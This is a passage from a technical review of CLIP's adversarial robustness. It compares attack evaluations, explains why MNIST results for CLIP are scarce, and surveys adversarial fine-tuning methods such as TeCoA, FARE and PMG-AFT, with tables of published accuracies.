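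Even 100 steps of PGD seem to stall on a few images. Naghavian and Tavassolipour report that CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 averages 2.15% over the budgets 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Since it is 2.42% at 1/255, it must average about 2.0% at the two larger budgets. Quadrupling the budget therefore hardly helped PGD, although AutoAttack had broken practically every image at the smallest budget. This is the levelling-off described above, on a small scale, and the step size may be the cause. Naghavian and Tavassolipour set it equal to the whole budget in their own tests, so PGD jumps between extreme values and cannot make fine adjustments.

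### Why a one-step test can rank CLIP above a robust model

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, reported that unmodified CLIP was more robust than XCiT-L12, a vision transformer from the RobustBench leaderboard trained for robustness. They compared the two because their evaluation method alters test images and relies on CLIP and two other models to confirm that each image still shows its original class, so it needs models that are hard to fool.

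Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison as a quick experiment with FGSM, but their table tracks the probabilities of the true class and the target class over 80 steps of a targeted attack. CLIP did better in that it gave the target class a probability of 33% after 80 steps, compared with 52% for XCiT. The appendix doesn't report robust accuracy, the attack budget or the number of images. They acknowledge that CLIP's decision changes to the target class if the attack continues.

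CLIP's advantage comes from its higher initial confidence, since the attack reduced its odds much faster than XCiT's. Before the attack, the odds of the true class over the target were about 130 to 1 for CLIP and 10 to 1 for XCiT. After 20 steps they were about 5 to 1 and 2 to 1, reductions by factors of 25 and 5. Over all 80 steps the factors were roughly 240 and 40. Initial confidence is a poor guide to robustness because it depends on the scale of the logits.

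A true single-step test can also get the ranking wrong because one step comes closer to the worst case for some models than for others. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CLIP's ResNet50x16 scores 62.8% under FGSM and the model that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images scores 56.1%, so a table with FGSM alone would put CLIP first. Under iterated attacks CLIP drops to 0%, while the adversarially trained model still scores 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Training on attacked images tends to make a network's response to small changes smoother, which brings a single step closer to the worst case. For CLIP, one full-sized step often overshoots the adversarial examples nearby.

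Zhang and colleagues offer two further arguments for trusting CLIP. The first is that an operator can use gradient masking and similar techniques to keep attackers away from CLIP's gradients. But anyone can download the original weights and compute the gradients on a private copy, and the NES results show that attackers can do considerable damage with query access alone.

Their second argument is that CLIP resists adversarial images made against other models. To support it, they started their evaluation from images that already contained an FGSM perturbation of 0.003 and said that this barely affected the result. Their measure is the tested model's accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of its clean accuracy. By their own reasoning, if the perturbation fooled CLIP, the harder images would drop out and the measure would rise. In their table it rises from 57.80 to 65.79, which does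 not prove that the perturbation fooled CLIP but is hard to read as evidence of resistance.

### Other image-text models

Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI's CLIP encoders. Wang, Jia and colleagues name BLIP, GLIP and GLIDE as similar models and leave their robustness to future work. *CLIPure* reports scores for three relatives of CLIP (EVA2-CLIP, CLIPA and CoCa), but with its defence applied, so those scores do not measure the robustness of the unmodified encoders.

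*CLIPure* does give scores for one very different undefended model, Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text but can also classify them. To classify an image, one adds noise to it, has the model predict the noise once for each class description, and picks the description that gives the best prediction. With this method, Stable Diffusion reached 87.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It scored 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the same as CLIP, and 38.8% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where CLIP scored 0.0%.

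The 38.8% should be checked with a stronger test before it is counted as robustness. The classifier depends on random noise, which RobustBench's rules exclude, and on many passes through a large network, so computing its gradients takes a lot of computation. The ℓ2 budget is also the smaller of the two. However, the same table includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a WideResNet with 94.8% clean accuracy, that scored 0.0% at both budgets, so the smaller budget alone does not explain the difference.

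## MNIST: few published scores for CLIP

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no robust accuracy on MNIST for CLIP or any other vision-language model, under any attack or perturbation budget. A thesis or an obscure appendix may still contain one, but the papers most likely to report one do not. Wang, Jia and colleagues attacked CLIP only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Robust CLIP* (2024), whose fine-tuning method FARE is a baseline in many later papers, covers ImageNet and 13 other datasets, which include satellite images, textures and tissue samples but no handwritten digits. The 16 datasets in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) don't include MNIST either.

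MNIST scores for CLIP are probably scarce largely because later papers tend to reuse the datasets of earlier ones, which leaves out whatever the early papers omitted. *CLIPure* reused the 13 datasets of *Robust CLIP*, and *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), which presents a test-time defence, justifies its choice of 16 datasets with the words "following previous work".

CLIP researchers in other areas often use MNIST. It is one of nine image tasks in *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026), which combines the weights of separately fine-tuned CLIP models, and one of eleven in *Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters* (2024). Neither comparison measures accuracy under attack.

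A search for "CLIP", "MNIST" and "adversarial" turns up *CLIP* (2021), a paper about a different CLIP, Cheap Lipschitz Training, which is a way of training small networks. Bungert, Raab and colleagues add a network's Lipschitz constant to the training loss as a penalty. This constant is the largest ratio between a change in the network's output and the change in the input that caused it. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, so they estimate it from a set of image pairs, which they keep adjusting to make the ratio larger. They report that the resulting MNIST classifiers withstand noise and attacks better than networks trained without the penalty. These results don't apply to OpenAI's CLIP, which appeared two months earlier.

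### CLIP's accuracy on clean digits

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is unusually low for CLIP on MNIST. Radford and colleagues report a zero-shot accuracy of 88% for their largest models and note that logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest classifiers, does better. The next table gives their zero-shot and linear-probe accuracies for five encoders, in per cent.

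| CLIP encoder | ImageNet, zero-shot | MNIST, zero-shot | MNIST, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 62.2 | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| ResNet50x4 | 65.8 | 75.2 | 98.5 |
| ResNet50x16 | 70.5 | 80.0 | 98.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.6 | 56.0 | 99.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3 | 87.2 | 99.2 |

ViT-B/16 is more accurate than two of the three ResNets on ImageNet but less accurate than all three on MNIST, so accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to accuracy on digits. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* both use ViT-B/16 for their main tests. If either paper had added MNIST, the unmodified model would have misclassified about 44% of the images before any attack.

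Radford and colleagues attribute the low score to CLIP's training data. They searched it for images resembling MNIST digits, both by meaning and by near-duplicate matching, and found almost none. By contrast, CLIP does well on digitally rendered text, which is common on the internet. They conclude that CLIP does little to fix the tendency of neural networks to fail on unfamiliar data. It relies instead on having so much training data that few inputs are unfamiliar, and MNIST is an easy counterexample.

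The image encoder still separates the ten digits almost perfectly despite having seen hardly any like them, since one extra layer is enough to reach 98 or 99% (last column of the table). The missing training images therefore seem to have harmed the match between digits and captions more than the image vectors themselves. Training on MNIST removes the problem. *Boosting Continual Learning* lists 59.4% for zero-shot CLIP and 99.6% after fine-tuning all of its weights.

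An attack on "CLIP on MNIST" could thus start from a clean accuracy of 56% or 99.6%, and the two attacks would test very different classifiers. In the zero-shot case, a low robust accuracy might be mostly due to the captions. Using a linear probe or a fine-tuned model rules out that explanation, but the score describes a classifier trained on digits. A linear probe can also cause problems of its own, as the masked CIFAR-10 scores of the standard ViT-B/16 showed.

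### Why MNIST scores do not compare with the others

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), another paper on a test-time defence, use a budget of 1/255 for their lighter tests. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is about 76 times as large.

A budget of 0.3 is less absurd than it looks, because the effect of a change on a classifier depends on its size relative to the contrast that carries the information. In MNIST the ink differs from the background by nearly the whole brightness range, so an attacker can remove about 30% of the contrast by changing the ink and another 30% by changing the background. If a cat's ear in a photograph differs from the wall behind it by 0.1, a budget of 8/255 is also about 30% of the difference. But photographs have contrasts of every size, many far below 0.1, and a model may depend on any of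 them, so no single factor converts an MNIST budget into a photographic one.

Matching the perturbation budgets wouldn't make MNIST and CIFAR-10 scores directly comparable either. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared models trained on the two datasets and found the MNIST models more robust, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. That could be because digits are easier to tell apart than objects, or because MNIST images are simpler. To separate these explanations, the experimenters built a hybrid dataset in which each image could be used for either digit or object recognition.

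Both explanations are partly right. The task matters, because on the same hybrid images, models trained to recognise the digit were more robust than models trained to recognise the object, apart from an exception in the first round of training. The images also matter, at least for two of the architectures, a fully connected network and the small convolutional network LeNet. For these, models trained on plain MNIST were more robust than models trained to find the digit in the hybrid images. CIFAR-10 models likewise did better than models that had to find the object in the hybrid images, with a few ties. A network can score well on MNIST because the task is easy and the background is empty, and neither is true of ImageNet.

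### How a threshold removes most of the attack

The empty background makes it almost trivial to defend against some attacks by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. If every pixel in a digit is either 0 or 1 (ink) and the attacker can change each by up to 0.3, background pixels stay between 0 and 0.3 and ink pixels between 0.7 and 1. Rounding then restores the original image exactly, so the classifier's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy.

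A network doesn't need a separate rounding step, because ordinary layers can learn one. Two standard units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs) per pixel are enough:

$$h(v)=\max\big(0,\ 2.5\,(v-0.3)\big)-\max\big(0,\ 2.5\,(v-0.7)\big).$$

This function gives 0 for any pixel value *v* of 0.3 or less and 1 for any value of 0.7 or more. Training on attacked digits encourages a network to learn a similar function.

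Real MNIST digits have grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, so rounding does not protect them perfectly. With rounding at 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip any pixel whose original value lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the classifier still has to cope with strokes that grow or shrink by a pixel. This problem nearly disappears at the budgets of the CLIP papers, because a change of 4/255 can flip only pixels within four grey levels of the threshold, which is 8 of the 256 possible values. Anyone could therefore put a threshold in front of CLIP and publish a robust accuracy on MNIST at 4/255 that nearly equals its accuracy on clean thresholded digits. Thresholding would ruin photographs, since most of their content lies in the intermediate values.

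Thresholds also interfere with gradient-based attacks. The function *h* is flat below 0.3 and above 0.7, so its gradient there is zero and gives FGSM and PGD no information about which pixels to change. Part of the robustness is real, because small changes within those ranges have no effect, and part may be gradient masking. This fits the finding in the AutoAttack paper that the gradient-free Square Attack did best on MNIST.

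The masking shows when the attacker switches to the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation of length 2 is small compared with what the ℓ∞ budget allows, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a length of 8.4. But it is enough to raise eight background pixels from 0 to 0.7, which a network that uses *h* treats as full ink. A gradient attack starting from the clean image has trouble finding those pixels because *h* is flat near 0.

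Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, found that PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner overestimated the ℓ2 robustness of provably robust networks and of networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, in some cases by a large margin. A learned threshold would help to explain this. Their own attack relies on the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, solves for the smallest adversarial perturbation within that image's region, then samples nearby regions and repeats, for 400 or 500 regions in all. Because it starts from a misclassified image, it needs no useful gradient at the original one.

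### What purpose-built classifiers have achieved

MNIST has still been useful to people who design classifiers for it, most of all for mathematical guarantees, because the networks can be small enough to prove things about. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes how to compute a convex region containing every output an allowed change to the input could produce, and then train the network on the worst point in that region. A convolutional network trained this way at ε = 0.1 had an error of 1.80% on clean digits and at most 5.82% under any attack within that limit, so its robust accuracy is at least 94.18%.

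The guarantee did not extend much beyond the ε used in training. The same method also gives the largest ε at which the proof holds for each test image, and robust training raised this to about 0.1. In 2020, the AutoAttack paper listed a model with a proven accuracy of 93.32% under attack at ε = 0.3, nearly the same accuracy as the earlier guarantee at three times the ε. This is higher than the best CLIP encoder's accuracy on clean digits.

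Stronger attacks have also lowered scores for networks without a proof of robustness, bringing the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues below 90% accuracy under attack. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) used an MNIST model trained on attacked images to compare versions of FAB, which later became part of AutoAttack. The model looked more robust under DeepFool than under FAB, although both attacks use a linear approximation of the decision boundary. DeepFool stops at the first boundary it crosses, whereas FAB keeps searching for a crossing closer to the original image.

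### What an informative CLIP test would state

To interpret a robust accuracy on MNIST, readers first need to know the model's clean accuracy, which encoder and captions the classifier used, and whether anyone fitted weights to labelled digits. A robust accuracy of 40% would be remarkable for zero-shot ViT-B/16, which has a clean accuracy of 56%, but mediocre for a fine-tuned model with a clean accuracy of 99.6%.

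The paper would also have to say whether the attacker changes the original MNIST image or the enlarged one given to CLIP. CLIP's usual input has 192 times as many values as an MNIST image, so an attacker who alters the enlarged image can add colour and detail that no 28 × 28 greyscale digit could contain. The attack is much harder at the same ε if it can change only the original 784 values, and only scores from that version are comparable with the published MNIST scores. The paper would need to mention any rounding or thresholding before the encoder too, for the reasons above.

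Testing CLIP on MNIST at a single perturbation budget would be a poor choice. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, unmodified CLIP scores 0.0% at 4/255 under both 50-step PGD and AutoAttack. Those images were not digits, but the same model could easily score zero on MNIST at 0.3, and testing only at 1/255 would leave out nearly all of the range in which MNIST classifiers differ. Measuring robust accuracy at several budgets from 1/255 to 0.3 would allow comparison with both CLIP and MNIST papers.

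FAB can produce such a curve in one run, because it looks for the smallest change that alters the label. At each step it treats the classifier as linear and estimates the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary between the true class *c* and another class *l* as

$$d_l(x)=\frac{\lvert Z_l(x)-Z_c(x)\rvert}{\lVert \nabla Z_l(x)-\nabla Z_c(x)\rVert_1}.$$

FAB moves towards the nearest boundary while staying as close as it can to the original image. Once the label changes, it goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. CLIP's learned scale factor cancels in the fraction, as it does in the DLR loss. But FAB needs gradients, and thresholding the input would remove them. In that case, the test should include Square Attack or another method that uses only the model's outputs.

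Anyone testing CLIP should also run the same attack code on an ordinary small MNIST network and on one trained on attacked digits. If the ordinary network kept a high accuracy at ε = 0.3, the attack would not be working properly, and CLIP's score could not be trusted.

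## CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images

AutoAttack leaves unmodified CLIP with almost no accuracy on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, even at a budget of 1/255. The most common remedy is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the finished model a little longer on images altered by an attack. Normally only the image encoder changes. Because the text encoder stays frozen, class descriptions keep their old vectors, and the model can still classify images from datasets not used in the fine-tuning.

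### An attack inside the training loop

The scheme comes from Mądry and colleagues, who trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models this way. It puts one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the image encoder. The inner maximisation keeps the weights fixed and uses PGD to look for the worst perturbation of each training image. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Each adjustment slightly changes the encoder's weak points, so PGD has to start again with the next batch.

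*Robust CLIP* uses batches of 128 ImageNet images and runs ten PGD steps of 1/255 on each image before updating the weights once, so every image goes through the network about 11 times. Two rounds through ImageNet's 1.28 million images take about 28 million passes. OpenAI trained CLIP for 32 rounds on 400 million image-text pairs, or 12.8 billion passes. Fine-tuning therefore takes about 0.2% as many passes as the original training, which is why researchers with a few graphics cards can do it.

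The ε in the formula is the perturbation budget used in training. The later test may use a different one, so a score is hard to interpret without both values.

### TeCoA: labels through text vectors

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, were the first to fine-tune CLIP for robustness on datasets it had not seen in the process. They called their loss TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). With Z for the logits, which here measure the similarity between an image and each class description, it is

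$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x,y)=-\log\frac{e^{Z_y(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{Z_k(x)}}.$$

*Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of such defences, describes TeCoA as having a different goal from ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training breaks the match between image and text vectors that zero-shot classification depends on, while TeCoA is meant to preserve it under attack. The mathematical change is modest. TeCoA uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but the classifier's last layer consists of frozen text vectors rather than newly trained weights.

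The loss protects only the match between images and the K descriptions on the training list, which for ImageNet are a thousand class names. *Robust CLIP* attributes TeCoA's drop in performance on other datasets to this limit. It also points out that cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so fine-tuning can freely change the length of the image vectors. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it can affect models such as LLaVA, which use the unnormalised vectors.

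### FARE: staying close to the original vectors

The alternative in *Robust CLIP*, called FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. It compares the new encoder's vector for an attacked image with the original encoder's vector for the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\lVert f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_{0}(x)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

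where *f*₀ is the original encoder. Since δ = 0 is among the allowed changes, a small loss also means that clean images keep nearly the vectors they had before. FARE therefore tries to protect everything CLIP could do with an image, including tasks for which nobody has yet written the descriptions.

A theorem in *Robust CLIP* limits how much this distance can affect classification. If an image's vector moves by a distance *d*, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2*d* divided by the length of the longer of the original and moved vectors. A small *d* therefore keeps the similarities close to their original values, but the bound is too loose to guarantee that the label stays the same. If the right class leads by 0.02, as in the earlier worked example, the lead is safe when every similarity changes by less than 0.01, which the theorem guarantees only if *d* is below half a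 per cent of the vector's length. Fine-tuning moves vectors enough to change many labels, as the accuracies below show.

*Robust CLIP* measured how far the image vectors moved on 500 ImageNet images. For clean images, the mean squared distance from the original vector was 292.7 for the TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255 and 47.6 for the corresponding FARE encoder. An attack at 4/255 raised these distances only to 335.0 and 81.9, while it produced a distance of 903.8 for unmodified CLIP. Both methods thus make the vectors stable under attack, but TeCoA moves them much farther from the originals than FARE does.

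### PMG-AFT: guidance from the original model

PMG-AFT, the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms. Write *x′* for the attacked image, *p*θ for the class probabilities of the model in training and *p*₀ for those of the original CLIP. The loss is then

$$L=L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x',y)+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\Vert\,p_0(x')\big)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x)\big).$$

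The KL divergence, D, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The α term pulls the model's predictions towards those of the original CLIP, and the β term pulls its predictions for attacked images towards its own predictions for the clean versions. The weights α and β are both 1 in the main tests.

Oddly, the α term uses the original model's predictions for the *attacked* image. The two models are identical at the start of training, so an image that fools one fools both. Later, the attack is tailored more to the fine-tuned model than to the original, so the original's predictions become more useful, but they are still not a natural source of robustness.

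The ablation supports this reading. Over 16 datasets, TeCoA's loss alone gives 46.99% clean accuracy and 26.96% accuracy under PGD-10 attack. Adding the α term, which uses the original model, raises clean accuracy by 11.3 points and robust accuracy by only 1.5. Adding the β term, which compares clean and attacked images, then raises robust accuracy by 3.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.6. So the α term's main effect is to preserve clean accuracy, and most of the added robustness comes from the β term.

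Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried matching feature vectors by Euclidean distance instead of matching predictions. Clean accuracy fell to 38.32% and robust accuracy to 22.90%, both worse than with TeCoA alone. FARE also matches vectors by Euclidean distance but gets much better results, probably because its target is the original vector of the clean image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues may also have chosen a poor weight for the distance term.

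*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) classifies FARE as feature-level guidance and PMG-AFT as prediction-level guidance. It describes a later method, AdvFLYP, that combines both with contrastive training on image-text pairs from the web.

### Scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The next table gives accuracies in per cent. "Two APGD attacks" means APGD-CE and targeted APGD-DLR, the first two components of AutoAttack.

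| Source | Method | Encoder | Training set | Training budget | Attack | Test budget | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | TeCoA | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | PGD-10 | 1/255 | 43.67 | 16.48 | 66.79 | 40.82 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | TeCoA | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 43.67 | 8.85 | 66.79 | 9.96 |
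| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | PMG-AFT | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | PGD-10 | 1/255 | 56.75 | 17.26 | 83.98 | 66.99 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | PMG-AFT | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 1/255 | 56.75 | 9.07 | 83.98 | 31.05 |
| *Robust CLIP* | TeCoA | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 2/255 | two APGD attacks | 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 87.5 | 63.7 |
| *Robust CLIP* | TeCoA | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 2/255 | two APGD attacks | 4/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 87.5 | 31.0 |
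| *Robust CLIP* | FARE | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 2/255 | two APGD attacks | 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 89.5 | 60.3 |
| *Robust CLIP* | FARE | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 2/255 | two APGD attacks | 4/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 89.5 | 25.9 |
| *Robust CLIP* | TeCoA | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 4/255 | two APGD attacks | 2/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 79.6 | 59.7 |
| *Robust CLIP* | TeCoA | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 4/255 | two APGD attacks | 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 79.6 | 37.1 |
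| *Robust CLIP* | FARE | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 4/255 | two APGD attacks | 2/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 77.7 | 57.3 |
| *Robust CLIP* | FARE | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 4/255 | two APGD attacks | 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 77.7 | 34.6 |

The ImageNet scores from *Robust CLIP* are not zero-shot, because both methods trained on ImageNet images and TeCoA also used their labels. All the CIFAR-10 scores are zero-shot. For models trained on TinyImageNet, the ImageNet scores are only partly zero-shot, because TinyImageNet consists of smaller versions of images from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

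The two sources also attack CIFAR-10 images at different sizes. *Robust CLIP* lets the attacker change the original 32 × 32 image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues first enlarge the image to 224 × 224, so an attacker who works on the enlarged image can change 49 times as many values.

In the tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, TeCoA seems to be no more robust than unmodified CLIP on CIFAR-10. It scores slightly lower under PGD-10 (40.82% against 42.18%) and one percentage point higher under AutoAttack, which is well within the sampling error. PMG-AFT's 31.05% under AutoAttack is a real improvement, though less than half the improvement measured under PGD-10. On ImageNet, the two methods score about the same under AutoAttack, at around 9%.

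The scores in *Robust CLIP* are far higher, even at larger attack budgets. Its encoder is bigger and its training set has five times as many classes, and both should help. The scores are also more trustworthy because a second evaluation supports them. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* ran AutoAttack on the public TeCoA and FARE weights for ViT-L/14, apparently those trained at 4/255, using 1,000 images per dataset. TeCoA scored 42.0% on ImageNet and 36.7% on CIFAR-10, while FARE scored 33.2% and 38.0%. All four scores agree with those in *Robust CLIP* to within sampling error.

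### What training with labels costs on other datasets

TeCoA does much better than FARE on ImageNet. Under attacks with a budget of 4/255, the TeCoA encoder trained for that budget keeps 44.3% accuracy, 11 points more than FARE's. Training TeCoA at 2/255 also raises clean ImageNet accuracy from the original model's 74.9% to 80.2%, because TeCoA learns from labels that zero-shot CLIP never had.

On the 13 other datasets in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuning on attacked images lowers average clean accuracy by 6 to 12 points with FARE and 13 to 19 with TeCoA. Unmodified CLIP averages 73.1%. When trained with perturbations of up to 2/255, FARE averages 67.0% and TeCoA 60.0%. At 4/255, the averages are 61.1% and 54.2%.

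This difference is almost invisible on CIFAR-10. When trained at 4/255, TeCoA has higher clean accuracy than FARE on CIFAR-10 (79.6% against 77.7%) and higher robust accuracy (37.1% against 34.6%), so the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results alone give no reason to choose FARE. Most of CIFAR-10's categories, such as airplanes, cats, dogs and trucks, are similar to ImageNet classes, and TeCoA's training list covers them well, but it does not cover car models. On the Stanford Cars dataset, clean accuracy falls from 77.9% to 37.9% with TeCoA and to 63.8% with FARE. On a dataset of flower species, it falls from 79.2% to 38.4% with TeCoA and to 58.1% with FARE.

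FARE does not always preserve accuracy, however. On EuroSAT's satellite images, CLIP's accuracy falls from 62.6% to 22.5% with TeCoA and 18.3% with FARE. FARE trains the encoder to preserve its vectors only for the training images, which come from ImageNet and include few satellite images.

*Robust CLIP* concludes that FARE is also slightly more robust than TeCoA across the 13 datasets at 4/255, with an average of 32.4% against 31.9%. That lead is due to PCAM, the set of medical images. PCAM has two classes, and the FARE encoder scores 50.0% on the clean images and 50.2% on the sample under attack. A model that gave every image the same label would also score about 50%, with or without an attack. TeCoA scores 44.0% under attack. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. At 2/255, FARE's lead is larger and doesn't depend on PCAM (45.5% against 41.8% without it).

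### From 1/255 to 4/255

*Robust CLIP* also fine-tuned the smaller ViT-B/32 and tested it at three budgets with the same two APGD attacks. The table gives the results in per cent. All four encoders were trained on ImageNet, and the averages cover the 13 other datasets.

| Test | TeCoA, weights of Mao and colleagues, trained at 1/255 | TeCoA, retrained at 1/255 | FARE, trained at 1/255 | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
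|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 54.6 | 70.3 | 62.1 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet, attack at 1/255 | 35.8 | 53.2 | 32.9 | – |
| ImageNet, attack at 2/255 | 20.1 | 34.5 | 12.2 | 29.6 |
| ImageNet, attack at 4/255 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 14.8 |
| Average, clean | 50.3 | 53.1 | 60.5 | 48.6 |
| Average, attack at 1/255 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 38.0 | – |
| Average, attack at 2/255 | 27.1 | 26.6 | 20.1 | 33.7 |
| Average, attack at 4/255 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 2.9 | 21.9 |

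Mao and colleagues reported an average improvement of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The scores for their weights support this at 1/255, where their encoder averages 38.2% on the 13 datasets and unmodified CLIP averages 0.3%. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objected that they had shown TeCoA to work only against extremely tiny perturbations. The scores support that objection too, since their encoder's accuracy falls to 3.4% at 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet.

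FARE loses less clean accuracy than TeCoA, but its robustness falls faster as attacks get stronger. When both are trained at 1/255, they are level on the 13 datasets against attacks of that size, but at 4/255 TeCoA's accuracy is 9.6% and FARE's is 2.9%.

Training at a larger budget improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy further. When *Robust CLIP* trained FARE at 4/255 instead of 1/255, its ImageNet score at 4/255 rose from 0.2% to 14.8%, while clean accuracy fell by 11 points on ImageNet and 12 on the other datasets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, however, found clean accuracy almost unaffected when they raised the training and test budgets for PMG-AFT and TeCoA together from 1/255 to 4/255 on a selection of datasets. That is hard to reconcile with the ViT-L/14 results in the earlier table, where just doubling the training budget lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 points for TeCoA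 and 12 for FARE.

None of these scores is for 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 keeps 44.04% accuracy at 8/255, more than the TeCoA and FARE encoders keep at 4/255. That classifier had the advantage of training on the test distribution, but it was trained on far less data than CLIP, which used 400 million pairs.

### How much depends on the training settings

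The two TeCoA models in the ViT-B/32 table share a method, encoder, training set and training budget. Mao and colleagues trained theirs for ten epochs (rounds through the data) with two PGD steps per image, while *Robust CLIP* used two epochs, ten steps and its own optimiser settings. The *Robust CLIP* version had higher ImageNet accuracy, by 15.7 points on clean images and 17.4 points on images attacked at 1/255. Robust accuracy on other datasets was almost the same for both models.

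A gain of that size from settings alone is larger than many of the gains that papers attribute to a new loss, so a new method can look better than an old one only because its developers tuned it more carefully. *AGFT* (2026), which presents another fine-tuning method, notes that PMG-AFT's default settings suit a dataset smaller than ImageNet and may not be best for ImageNet training. For its comparison, it retunes PMG-AFT's learning rate and leaves the other settings unchanged.

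The learning rate also affects the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In *Robust CLIP*, a rate ten times higher raised the robust accuracy of FARE's ViT-B/32 encoder on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered its average clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. *Robust CLIP* uses the lower rate to preserve clean accuracy. Replacing the squared Euclidean distance in the loss with the sum of absolute differences changed no score by more than half a point.

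### Attention maps and captions

Much of the later work tries to make better use of text. TGA-ZSR is a fine-tuning method that uses text-guided attention, a map of how strongly each region of an image matches the class description. According to *AGFT*, TGA-ZSR has two parts, an attention refinement module and an attention-based model constraint. The first pulls the map of an attacked image towards the map that the original CLIP produces for the clean image. The second keeps the maps of clean images close to those of the original CLIP.

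*Quality Text, Robust Vision* replaces labels with captions. The vision-language model InternVL-2.5-8B writes a caption of about 50 words for each ImageNet training image. The paper's method, QT-AFT, combines two losses, FARE's distance and CLIP's original training loss, which is lower when an image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. The training attack changes each image to increase both losses.

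Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose the third approach, semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*. Instead of one template per class, SAFT uses several descriptions from a language model, such as "a furry mammal with four legs that barks" for a dog. It drops descriptions that lie far from the class name in CLIP's text space, which removes most hallucinated ones, and keeps the best five. The training attack lowers the image's average similarity to these five descriptions. The rest of the loss is the same as in TGA-ZSR.

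The table shows how these methods score under AutoAttack, in per cent. SAFT-L is the version whose descriptions come from a text-only language model.

| Source | Method | Encoder | Training set | Training budget | Attack | Test budget | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | TeCoA | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 63.3 | 32.8 | 75.2 | 32.2 |
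| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | PMG-AFT | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 55.6 | 30.1 | 76.6 | 36.7 |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | FARE | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 64.5 | 30.7 |
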